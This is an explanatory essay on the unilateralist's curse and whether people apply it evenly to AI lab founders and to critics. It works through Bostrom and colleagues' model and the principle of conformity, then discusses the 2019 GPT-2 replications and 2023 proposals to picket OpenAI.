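# The unilateralist's curse: is it applied to critics of AI labs but not to the labs' founders?

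## What the unilateralist's curse is and the charge of one-sided use

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone, because the member with the highest estimate of the act's value decides for everybody. In debates about AI risk, people often cite it against those who want to publish a risky model, picket a company or raise a public alarm. Critics reply that the most optimistic people also act alone when they found a frontier lab (one that trains AI models at or near the most capable yet built) or train a larger model, and that the argument seldom restrains them.

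Hornbein (2020) noticed this pattern in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, remarking that people on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, tend to bring up the curse when they hope to stop someone from doing something they consider harmful. This is his impression, and he gives no count.

*The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, a primer on the EA Forum (the message board of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), applies the argument to both critics and labs. One example is shouting from the mountain tops that AI will kill everyone, which almost anybody could do and which, according to the primer, the movement had considered and largely decided against. In another, four organisations can each deploy an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. They put the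 chance that it kills everyone at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The fourth finds its figure acceptable and deploys, and the world ends. The lab example is labelled "purely hypothetical" and concerns a future release, while readers could act on the advice about shouting immediately. The charge of one-sided use is therefore best read as a claim about decisions that the labs and their backers have already made. One critic extends it to Open Philanthropy, a funder that gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

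### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people design defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

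In the mathematical model behind the story, each of N agents can carry out an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value V*, positive if it does good on balance and negative if it does harm, but no agent knows V*. Each agent has an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d, and goes ahead if and only if that estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that the right outcome is for everyone to hold back. An agent holds back when V* + d is zero or less, which means when d is no greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is at most x. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

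P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Now take errors from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and set V* = −1, so that the harm is about the size of an ordinary error of judgement. F(1) is roughly 0.84, and a single agent therefore goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance that somebody does so is about 50%. With five it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Each agent is exactly as careful as before, and only the number of them has changed. The same formula gives the figures for an initiative twice as harmful:

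| Number able to act alone | Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

In another of the paper's examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

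If V* is +1 and there are five agents, the group misses out on this good initiative only when all five underestimate it badly enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand tries. The group leans towards action even though none of its members does. As N grows, P approaches 1, with one exception. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), shows that if errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit, no agent ever overestimates it enough to act.

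This result is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Each bidder separately estimates an item's value, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner overpays, and more bidders make a larger overpayment likely. The winner's curse hurts a bidder who wants something for herself, while the unilateralist's curse hurts everyone, even though all the agents in the model are trying to serve the common good. The unilateralist's curse is also roughly the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that the average judgement of a large group tends to be close to the truth if its members are better than chance and err independently. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the group's highest judgement, which drifts further from the truth as the group grows.

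Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse for irreversible steps but also arises, in a milder form, for reversible ones, because undoing a step takes resources and the damage may be done before anyone notices it. They add that a wasteful tug-of-war could develop between those who keep taking a step and those who keep reversing it.

### What the model assumes

The model applies to a picket or a company only if its assumptions hold there. The rise from 16% to 82% depends on independent errors. If ten people have learned from the same teachers and share the same mistake, they behave like one person, and the chance of a wrong act falls back towards 16%, though this doesn't help when the shared mistake is the one at issue. Dependence also weakens appeals to the majority. A commenter on Hornbein's post imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion on some topic from a single guru.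 By a simple count, anything the guru favours has broad backing and anything he opposes is "unilateral". But if the remaining 10% follow many different gurus and all think this one wrong, their agreement may be the better evidence.

The model also assumes that every agent acts for the common good, whereas real agents have shares, reputations and rivals. A note in the 2013 version describes two ways the self-interested case can go wrong from the public's point of view. What is good for the agent may be bad for everyone else, or the agent may overestimate even its own gain. A profit motive therefore puts a founder partly outside the model, but it is no reason to worry less. The notes also cover temperament. If the people in a position to act are optimists by nature, the risk of a wrong act rises even when there is only one of them. One can accuse a founder of such optimism without mentioning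 the curse, because it is a separate fault.

The curse is harder to apply when people disagree about values. In a variant of the EA Forum primer's lab example, all four organisations agree that deployment carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Three refuse because they count the loss of all future generations. The fourth counts only the people now alive, expects their lives to improve greatly, and deploys. None of the four has made an estimation error, so it is hard to say whose figure is too high. When people want different things, there is no single V* for them to misjudge, and the case for restraint needs another basis, such as the claim that nobody should impose such a risk on people who reject it.

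Finally, the model assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. This fits the publication of a formula, which has the same effects whoever publishes it, but it fits the founding of a company much less well. Someone who founds a lab because careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless people do is rejecting this assumption. If the founder is right, the simple model does not describe the decision. But several would-be founders can each believe that they are the careful ones, and that belief is also an estimate, subject to error. The group most confident in its own care will be the most likely to start.

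A related defence is that someone else would have done it anyway. In the model, an agent changes the outcome only if no one else would have acted; otherwise, joining in does neither good nor harm. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether a second or third lab only repeats what the first would have done or speeds up the whole field, and the 2016 paper's model has no term for speed.

Far more people can protest against AI labs than can pay for a frontier training run, so N is larger for protesters and there is a greater chance that at least one of them errs. This justifies some extra suspicion of protests. But it doesn't clear the labs, because by the table above ten organisations are enough to make a moderately harmful step very likely. The formula also measures only how often mistakes happen, and a fair comparison would have to include how much damage each one does.

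### When one member can block

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic member can then stop it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what a resolution would achieve. The United States said it vetoed a 2011 draft condemning Israeli settlements because the resolution would hinder peace talks.

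"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes these spoiler cases as formally equivalent to the original, with the sign reversed. If a treaty has a value of +1 and any one of five states can sink it, the chance that at least one state misjudges the treaty and sinks it is 58%, the same as the chance that at least one of five agents launches a project worth −1. A lone objector should therefore be slower to refuse, just as a lone enthusiast should be slower to act.

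The unilateralist's curse applies to anyone who can settle a matter alone, whether by acting or by refusing, so it is not an argument for doing nothing. This matters a good deal for the charge of one-sided use. A reader who assumes the present course needs no justification will notice only the people who depart from it, but that habit is a form of status quo bias and has no basis in the formula.

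### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. It applies in a unilateralist situation, where each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. Under the principle, a member who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act or block alone, by the amount that would cancel the group's bias if everyone did the same. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply.

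One remedy is for the members to pool their evidence and arguments before any of them acts, in the hope of resolving their disagreement. This often fails, because members may not know who the others are, discussion takes time, and well-informed people can still disagree after hearing everything. In the HIV case, sharing the information with everyone concerned would also come close to the disputed act itself.

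Another remedy is to discount one's own estimate, as sensible bidders do when they bid below what they think an item is worth. The agent asks what the initiative is likely to be worth given that her estimate is the highest in the group and that everybody else has decided against it. The paper works this out for a case in which the initiative's true value, V*, and the errors in the agents' estimates all come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. If four agents use that threshold and the initiative is worth −1, each needs an error greater than 2 before acting, which happens about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of them acts falls from 50% to about 9%. The drawback is that good initiatives are blocked more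 often. An initiative worth +1 goes ahead about 94% of the time, where previously it almost always did.

Few people could actually do this calculation, because it requires some idea of how many others are in the same position, how wrong they tend to be and whether they are using the same rule. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes the method as typically infeasible for human beings, whose values seldom come as a single number.

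The reasoning behind the discount shows that the curse depends on naive agents. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later post on the model, sets up the HIV story as a game in which each scientist has a private impression, good or bad, of what publication would do. If everyone with a good impression publishes, a scientist with a good impression should reason that her choice matters only when nobody else publishes, which would mean that all the others had bad impressions. Her impression is no more reliable than theirs, so she should keep quiet. But if all the scientists keep quiet whatever their impressions, their silence reveals nothing, and she should go back to trusting her own impression. The solution is for each scientist with a good impression to publish with some probability between zero and one.

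The post's example has fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time. Good and harmful publications are equally likely at the start, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the scientists cannot consult one another, each should publish on a good impression only about 15% of the time. Harmful work then appears in roughly 43% of the cases where it could, compared with nearly 99% if everyone follows a first impression and less than 2% if the group decides by majority vote. This suggests that even clever private reasoning is a poor substitute for asking the others.

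The remaining way to comply is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic member will work. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though it does not recommend this. It suggests following existing laws and customs where these already guard against solo action, or holding a majority vote and abiding by it. Where a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine how it would go and act accordingly. The paper also cites a precedent for creating a new procedure where none existed. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled the conditions for resuming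 it.

Each version has a gap that matters for AI. If countries have no common law on a subject and each developer defers to its own government, the curse recurs among governments, and the one most favourable to the technology is the likeliest to permit it. A vote also requires deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider polling those capable of the act, who are easy to identify, but note that this group may be skewed, since some people lack the capacity only because they judged the initiative a bad idea and never developed it. A vote among organisations able to train a frontier model would leave out everyone who had thought about building one and declined. Bostrom and colleagues also consider widening the vote to everyone the initiative affects, but they leave the matter open.

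### Builders, leakers and mavericks

The examples in the 2016 paper include other actions as well as disclosures, so the charge of one-sidedness does not hold against the theory itself. The disclosure examples include the HIV variant, a sports team's surprise party and a 1979 article in *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Other examples include a nation that starts a geoengineering programme, researchers who release an organism with a gene drive (a technique that passes an altered gene to nearly all offspring), and Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that they "could do little harm". The short definition on the EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* page also uses both kinds of example, listing weapons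 leaks alongside geoengineering and rabbits.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat belongs to both groups. In 1939 he noticed that uranium gives off more neutrons when it splits than it takes to split it, and saw that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. The paper leaves open whether his decision to confide in colleagues was a mistake, but treats it as a unilateral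 act of the kind its model describes. The theory therefore does not exempt a founder who acts because a worse party might get there first, as Rotblat did. Any one-sidedness lies in how people have used the theory since.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also acknowledges that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity to its principle would have made history go better, since dissidents and visionaries whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what people now count as progress. Its main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had followed the principle and imagined a vote among those people, he would have had to keep silent.

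Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined electorate could be wider than the people with clearance, and that many outsiders would have voted for the leak. This defends Ellsberg but weakens the principle, because whoever decides who belongs to the group can then largely choose the verdict. Widening the electorate also works against insiders of every kind. The staff of AI companies might vote to train a larger model, while a vote among everyone who would live with the result might go the other way. The 2013 version also raised the worry that conformity might strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example was a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could wreck it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss stays ready to leave as soon as he thinks it best, whatever the others say. The published paper omits that passage, along with a remark that the principle seemed to tell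 Galileo to obey the Church.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why lone action might have paid off historically. Successes may be more memorable than failures. Humanity may have been lucky, with its many separate gambles on science amounting to one large bet that succeeded. Or past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, so that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right level of independent action. If this last explanation is right, the principle of conformity helps only where the bias towards acting alone outweighs whatever already holds people back.

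Hornbein treats the concession as the main finding. He adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others to the list of beneficial loners, and argues that loyalty, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of improving anything already discourage solo action enough. He allows an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where he thinks the dangers are well understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. His argument works better as a warning against applying the principle everywhere than as evidence about AI, since a list of people whom history vindicated is little evidence of how often such people were wrong. But his reasons for leniency and the original paper's own condition both suggest that the discount should be heaviest for people whom little else restrains. A protester who risks arrest and the disapproval of friends already faces many restraints. Whether a founder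 with willing investors faces as many would have to be checked case by case.

### Where other safeguards are missing

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks when it makes a practical difference. He thinks it often makes little, because institutions already allow for the error. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening, and sees a warning of possible side effects, should pass the molecule on even though many competitors are screening too. Later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Markets similarly depend on people pursuing ideas that most others think worthless, even though most of those ideas are worthless. The curse means that an individual entrepreneur's venture will probably fail, but it is not an argument against entrepreneurship.

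Someone defending the founders of AI labs could borrow this reasoning, and it would hold up if something downstream caught the bad ideas before they did serious harm. Armstrong lists the conditions under which that doesn't happen. One is tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extreme disaster, where experience is scarce and people's estimates differ widely because they rest on models. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which the researchers defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. Another is weak regulation. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control pollution, and Armstrong thinks the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care for that reason. The last is new technology, which regulators seldom anticipate.

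He names Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple as companies that could put an innovation in front of so many people so quickly that regulators would be unlikely to remove it if it proved both popular and harmful to a large class of people. He says such a firm should consider the curse before launching. It may still go ahead, but it should not rely on its own first judgement. Smaller companies have less need to worry because regulators can more easily deal with their products afterwards. He singles out future artificial intelligence, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as needing extra caution because it is at once a tail risk, an under-regulated area and a new technology.

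## Publishing a copy of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, dated 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI decided not to release the full version because people could use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Outsiders able to copy the model had to decide whether to respect that choice.

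The full version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model without asking the developer. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, along with a technical paper. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications.

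MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought withholding the full model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* agreed that misuse was a fair concern but argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology and was unnecessary for GPT-2. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

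### Two copies

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 model. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the project took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google lent him the expensive part, a large cluster of its AI chips, through a programme that gives researchers free computing. He planned to publish the copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released a smaller version, which was still slightly larger than any model OpenAI had released by then. On 13 June he announced that he would not publish the full copy.

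*OpenGPT-2* describes how Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, made a better copy. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected their own set of web pages. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again supplied the computing. The copy did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test texts. They released it in August, shortly after OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

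They had two reasons for publishing their copy. OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, but two beginners had reproduced it, so many other people could too. Language models were also the best available tool for detecting text written by language models, so people defending against such text needed one.

OpenAI released its own full model in November, nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Larger language models had appeared since August, but the company kept to its schedule so that later developers would have a complete example of a staged release to study.

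### What persuaded Leahy

Leahy had published a long essay alongside his technical post, arguing for release and asking readers to show him where he was wrong. Three OpenAI researchers, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the decision internally far more than its announcement suggested. Clark also told him about possible dangers of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy found this reassuring, but it did not change his mind.

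Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded Leahy not to publish. As Leahy retold the argument, GPT-2 itself hardly mattered, but somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and researchers would by then need an accepted custom of respecting one another's safety concerns. If people who postponed a release were ridiculed or overtaken, everyone would learn to hurry. Leahy still stood by most of his essay, and he reported that many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps most, had supported publication.

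This argument differs from the unilateralist's curse because Leahy kept his estimate and changed only his actions. His position resembles the "comply in action, defy in thought" version of the principle of conformity, though he reached it by thinking about precedent. The name seems to have come from an observer who summarised the episode for a forum and praised Leahy's open consultation as the way to escape Bostrom's curse.

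His copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports scores on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released. This briefly inclined him to publish it after all. He held back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and because publishing would undercut what he now wanted to say about cooperation.

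Forum readers argued over how much credit Leahy deserved. One thought he gave way because important people had treated him with respect, and that withholding a model that didn't work was purely symbolic. Another pointed out that an hour with OpenAI's staff had not changed his mind, which weakens the theory that status swayed him. Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic. It is evidence that a potential copier will listen to argument, but there is little evidence that his restraint prevented any harm.

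### Who deferred to whom

Leahy offered the public something like a veto over a model he had already made. OpenAI also consulted people, but on a narrower question. In its February post, it thanked eleven readers of drafts, including Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The model already existed by then, so these readers could at most affect what the company published about it. In its 2019 posts on GPT-2, OpenAI repeatedly invited discussion of what developers should release, but never asked whether it should train a larger model.

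The February post addresses the question only indirectly. It says the innovations behind GPT-2 are so central to AI research that controlling work in this area would slow the progress of AI as a whole. OpenAI treated that as an obstacle to control, but someone who thought the field was moving too fast would have seen the slowdown as a reason for it.

A year later OpenAI had GPT-3, a much larger successor. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), acknowledges that GPT-3's text is harder to tell from human writing than that of smaller models, which could advance harmful uses as well as good ones. OpenAI had given much the same reason for withholding GPT-2. It did not release GPT-3's weights, and instead sold access to the model running on its own computers. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) says that OpenAI broke the field's existing release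 norms twice, by delaying GPT-2 and by selling access to GPT-3.

OpenAI therefore held back on publication but not on training. This was arguably reasonable, since a company can monitor and withdraw a model that stays on its own servers. But competitors also learn from a successful training run that larger models work better. It is hard to say how much OpenAI's results hurried other developers, because some were already training large models themselves. By August 2019, as OpenAI noted, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

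Leahy did not show the same deference over GPT-3. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group whose first aim was to replicate the model, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*. He has since said that the group delayed or withheld some discoveries because they seemed dangerous, and that it released nothing that would advance the frontier.

### How well the model fits

In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If publishing a copy was harmful by about the size of one ordinary error of judgement, each group had about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of six would do so is 1 − 0.84^6, or about 65%. OpenAI's count may not include the Brown students, who tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed, so there may have been a seventh group.

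But the errors were far from independent. Everyone involved had read OpenAI's reasons, and both the Grover team and Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, had followed OpenAI's example by keeping their largest models private. This shared reasoning lowers the 65% and may explain why nobody published a full-size copy for six months.

Those six months also bear on the students' defence that their work was "not unique". Several groups could have published but had not, so the students' choice probably changed the outcome for the two months or so before OpenAI released the original. Lab founders who offer this defence face the same question of whether anyone else was about to act.

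Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them, but a developer who withholds a model can still release it later. This is a strong reason for a lone copier to wait, and also a reason to scrutinize OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 that February. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concede that secrecy was no longer workable once the company had described GPT-2 and released the small version, because motivated people could reproduce the larger versions. *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in AVID's database of AI vulnerabilities, notes that the Brown copy drew on information OpenAI had published. The announcement was therefore irreversible too, and OpenAI made it on its own judgement.

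Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found a few explicit plans for misuse but no actual misuse. They attributed the early interest to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had faded by mid-May. They could detect amateurs this way, but not the well-funded state groups that worried them most. Research partners showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But the last release added little to the danger. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public.

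On this evidence, the true value of publishing a copy in August 2019 was probably close to zero, and a mistake in either direction would have done little harm. Willison (2024) remarked in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of this class for about $20. He linked to an essay in which Clark, by then at the rival lab Anthropic, looked back on the decision to withhold. Clark compared such forecasts to financial trading, where a person can be right about what is coming and badly wrong about when.

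### Vetoes and the even-handed rule

People who withhold something also rely on an estimate of harm, and Clark's remark is a reminder that this estimate can be too high. The blogger Zack Davis developed this point in 2020. Suppose a website has several people check each post for dangerous information before publication, and any one of them can block it. An author who publishes against everyone's advice is liable to the curse, but so is a reviewer who blocks a post that all the others consider harmless. The reviewer's case is the original paper's spoiler case applied to an editorial board. Davis linked it to the heckler's veto, in which somebody silences a speaker by objecting loudly enough. He admitted suspecting that people sometimes cite the curse when their real aim is to protect a group's power, though he said he might be paranoid.

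The exchange had begun with a post attacking the credibility of the US Centers for Disease Control early in the covid epidemic. A commenter argued that an even-handed version of the curse would discount both sides, because if people are imperfect judges of how bad something is, whoever vetoes it has probably overestimated how bad it is. The curse would favour restraint only if a wider spread of outcomes did more harm than good. The commenter doubted this for blog posts that criticise institutions, because a wider spread brings more good criticism as well as more bad. The opponent replied that the curse matters most when the risks are large, and that undermining the one institution able to respond to a new epidemic went beyond ordinary criticism.

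Both were partly right. The wish to withhold gives nobody's estimate special authority, but the two possible errors need not be equally serious. One reason, identified by another participant in the debate, is that a veto blocks an action only if nobody can get round it. OpenAI could not stop six other groups from publishing, so an exaggerated fear would have delayed publication by at most nine months, while a premature release of something truly dangerous would have been permanent. In a case like GPT-2, the discount should therefore be larger for the copiers than for the company. No such comparison favours OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3, because nobody outside the company could veto it.

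A developer may also have self-interested reasons for withholding a model. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that interested parties could use cautious release policies to suppress unwelcome findings without being accused of censorship. It added that secrecy might drive people to recreate systems in secret, without proper controls. OpenAI's sale of access to GPT-3 protected the public from some misuse and also brought in revenue, and outsiders could not tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

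### Release and restriction in 2026

Some developers still withhold their models, and others still publish them. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to a select group of large technology companies, so that they could find and fix security flaws. The blogger ldstephens repeats reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and doubts that anyone can contain such a model for long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means that people can download its parameters.

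*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to compare the two policies. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar capability another way, such as through theft, independent development or a competitor's release. Suppose members of a group find a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that one of them still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders with few resources, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 39% of those attackers and 50% of those defenders would still lack the capability, so an immediate release would have benefited the defenders more.

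Publishing the copy would also have given amateur attackers nearly all of their access to such a model, since they have almost no other way to get one. That alone can reverse the conclusion about whether to publish. The rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and each of the four policies in Commey's simulations, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some of them.

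Access to weights is also less useful when a model is very large. The Brown students let anyone try their copy through a free Google service, whereas Commey mentions Kimi K3 as a model that people can use only if they also have the necessary computing power. That favours rich attackers over poor defenders even after a release. But a competitor's release can provide a substitute for a withheld model, so each developer that publishes weights shortens the delay that others gain by withholding theirs. Anthropic's restriction can last only until the most optimistic maker of a comparable model decides to publish.

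## Picketing OpenAI in 2023

When people on LessWrong and the EA Forum proposed protests against AI companies in the spring of 2023, other members soon raised the unilateralist's curse. Almost anybody can picket an office, whereas only a handful of groups had the skill and computing power to copy GPT-2.

The proposals drew on two recent texts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

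### The picket proposal

A software engineer from Portland, Oregon, wrote on LessWrong that GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's articles had been his wake-up call. He planned to fly to San Francisco in about two weeks and organise a week-long picket of OpenAI's headquarters. He hoped for press coverage that would tell people about the dangers and bring in recruits. He had not settled on a message or demands, and he asked readers for help with both, and for money and a place to stay.

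The post's net vote score fell to −30. One critic thought that if protesters forced OpenAI to take a side on AI development, it would choose development and then cooperate less with people working quietly on safety. Others thought the plan was incompetent because it had no concrete policy demand, and because supporters who turned up at a random hour during the week would probably find nobody there and leave. Another reader advised him to spend perhaps a few months forming a small working group, settling on one message and working out whom he needed to influence, and only then to choose a tactic. The picket's main defender replied that most social movements start with a small protest.

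The moderator who had approved the post wanted its author to hear such criticism. When the engineer posted again, still intending to carry out his plan, the moderator took the second post down and urged him to be wary of unilateralist's curses. In the same comment, the moderator called it "pretty horrific" that some people seemed willing to do things that could destroy everything for everyone. The moderator thus condemned the developers morally but applied the curse only to the picketer, which is the pattern that critics complain of. However, the moderator was replying to the picketer, and could remove his post but had no power over the labs.

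### The direct-action thread

The EA Forum post *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* went well beyond picketing. It listed nine possible tactics, most of them from the British climate movement, including strikes by AI researchers, roadblocks, occupying offices, vandalising art and sabotaging computing infrastructure. The proposer expected disruption to bring publicity, force governments and companies to consider the issue, and eventually lead to a moratorium on AI development. A moratorium seemed easier to win than a global end to new fossil fuel licences, since there was arguably less to lose and the companies were fewer and perhaps less powerful.

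A commenter linked to the picket post and warned that this was potentially "a unilateralist-curse-type situation". The proposer first thought he meant a pause, in which one well-meaning government stops while worse ones continue. The commenter explained that he meant the protesters. In his example, many LessWrong readers consider blockading OpenAI's offices while yelling that AI will kill everyone. Most conclude that this would do harm, because it might turn engineers against safety work, polarise the issue, spread killer-robot clichés and make AI safety research look crazy. A small minority disagrees and goes ahead. He thought that people in this position should coordinate with a larger group, think more carefully and listen to other people's arguments.

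The proposer asked if he would say the same about protests against fossil fuel companies. He gave three reasons why he would not, or not as strongly. Experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, but not that AI will cause extinction. There had already been many fossil fuel protests, so one more was unlikely to do serious damage or set the tone for later efforts. And clumsy climate policies often still cut emissions somewhat, while clumsy AI policies might not help at all. He wasn't sure about direct action on AI, but leaned against it.

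The proposer answered each objection. People could want a moratorium without believing in extinction, the proposer argued, because there are other routes to catastrophe, and a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers had found a median estimate of existential risk of 32.5%. The proposer also asked whether the commenter thought climate protest did more harm than good, and argued that the danger of clumsy policy was a reason for competent policy rather than no policy.

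The survey is weak evidence of consensus, because people who research AI risk are more likely than other experts to think the risk is large. But even agreement about the problem would not fully support the commenter's argument. In the model, agents misjudge the value of an action, and people who agree completely about carbon dioxide can still misjudge the value of a roadblock. His second reason is better, though it would have applied equally to the first climate protests, and each new AI protest weakens it.

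The proposer also asked if the commenter sided with "the majority of OpenAI people", although he had been talking about LessWrong readers. This may have been a slip, but it raises the question of who should get a vote. OpenAI's staff and LessWrong's readers might both have voted against a blockade, but for different reasons. Neither of them applied the curse to OpenAI's own decisions.

### How far the curse applies to a picket

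The commenter's best point is that many people could act. If a picket does about as much harm as the typical error people make in judging its value, and ten people consider it independently, the simple model gives an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead, and LessWrong has far more than ten readers.

Picketers also have to travel, and they risk ridicule and sometimes arrest. A reader of the EA Forum primer on the curse called this kind of barrier "activation energy". Suppose the trouble keeps people from acting unless the good they expect to do exceeds 1, the size of an ordinary error. Someone would then have to overestimate a picket worth −1 by more than 2 to go ahead. The chance that at least one of ten people does so falls to 21%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for a group of four, so the inconvenience of protesting already makes a small group about as cautious as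 they advise. But in a group of 200, the chance rises to 99%.

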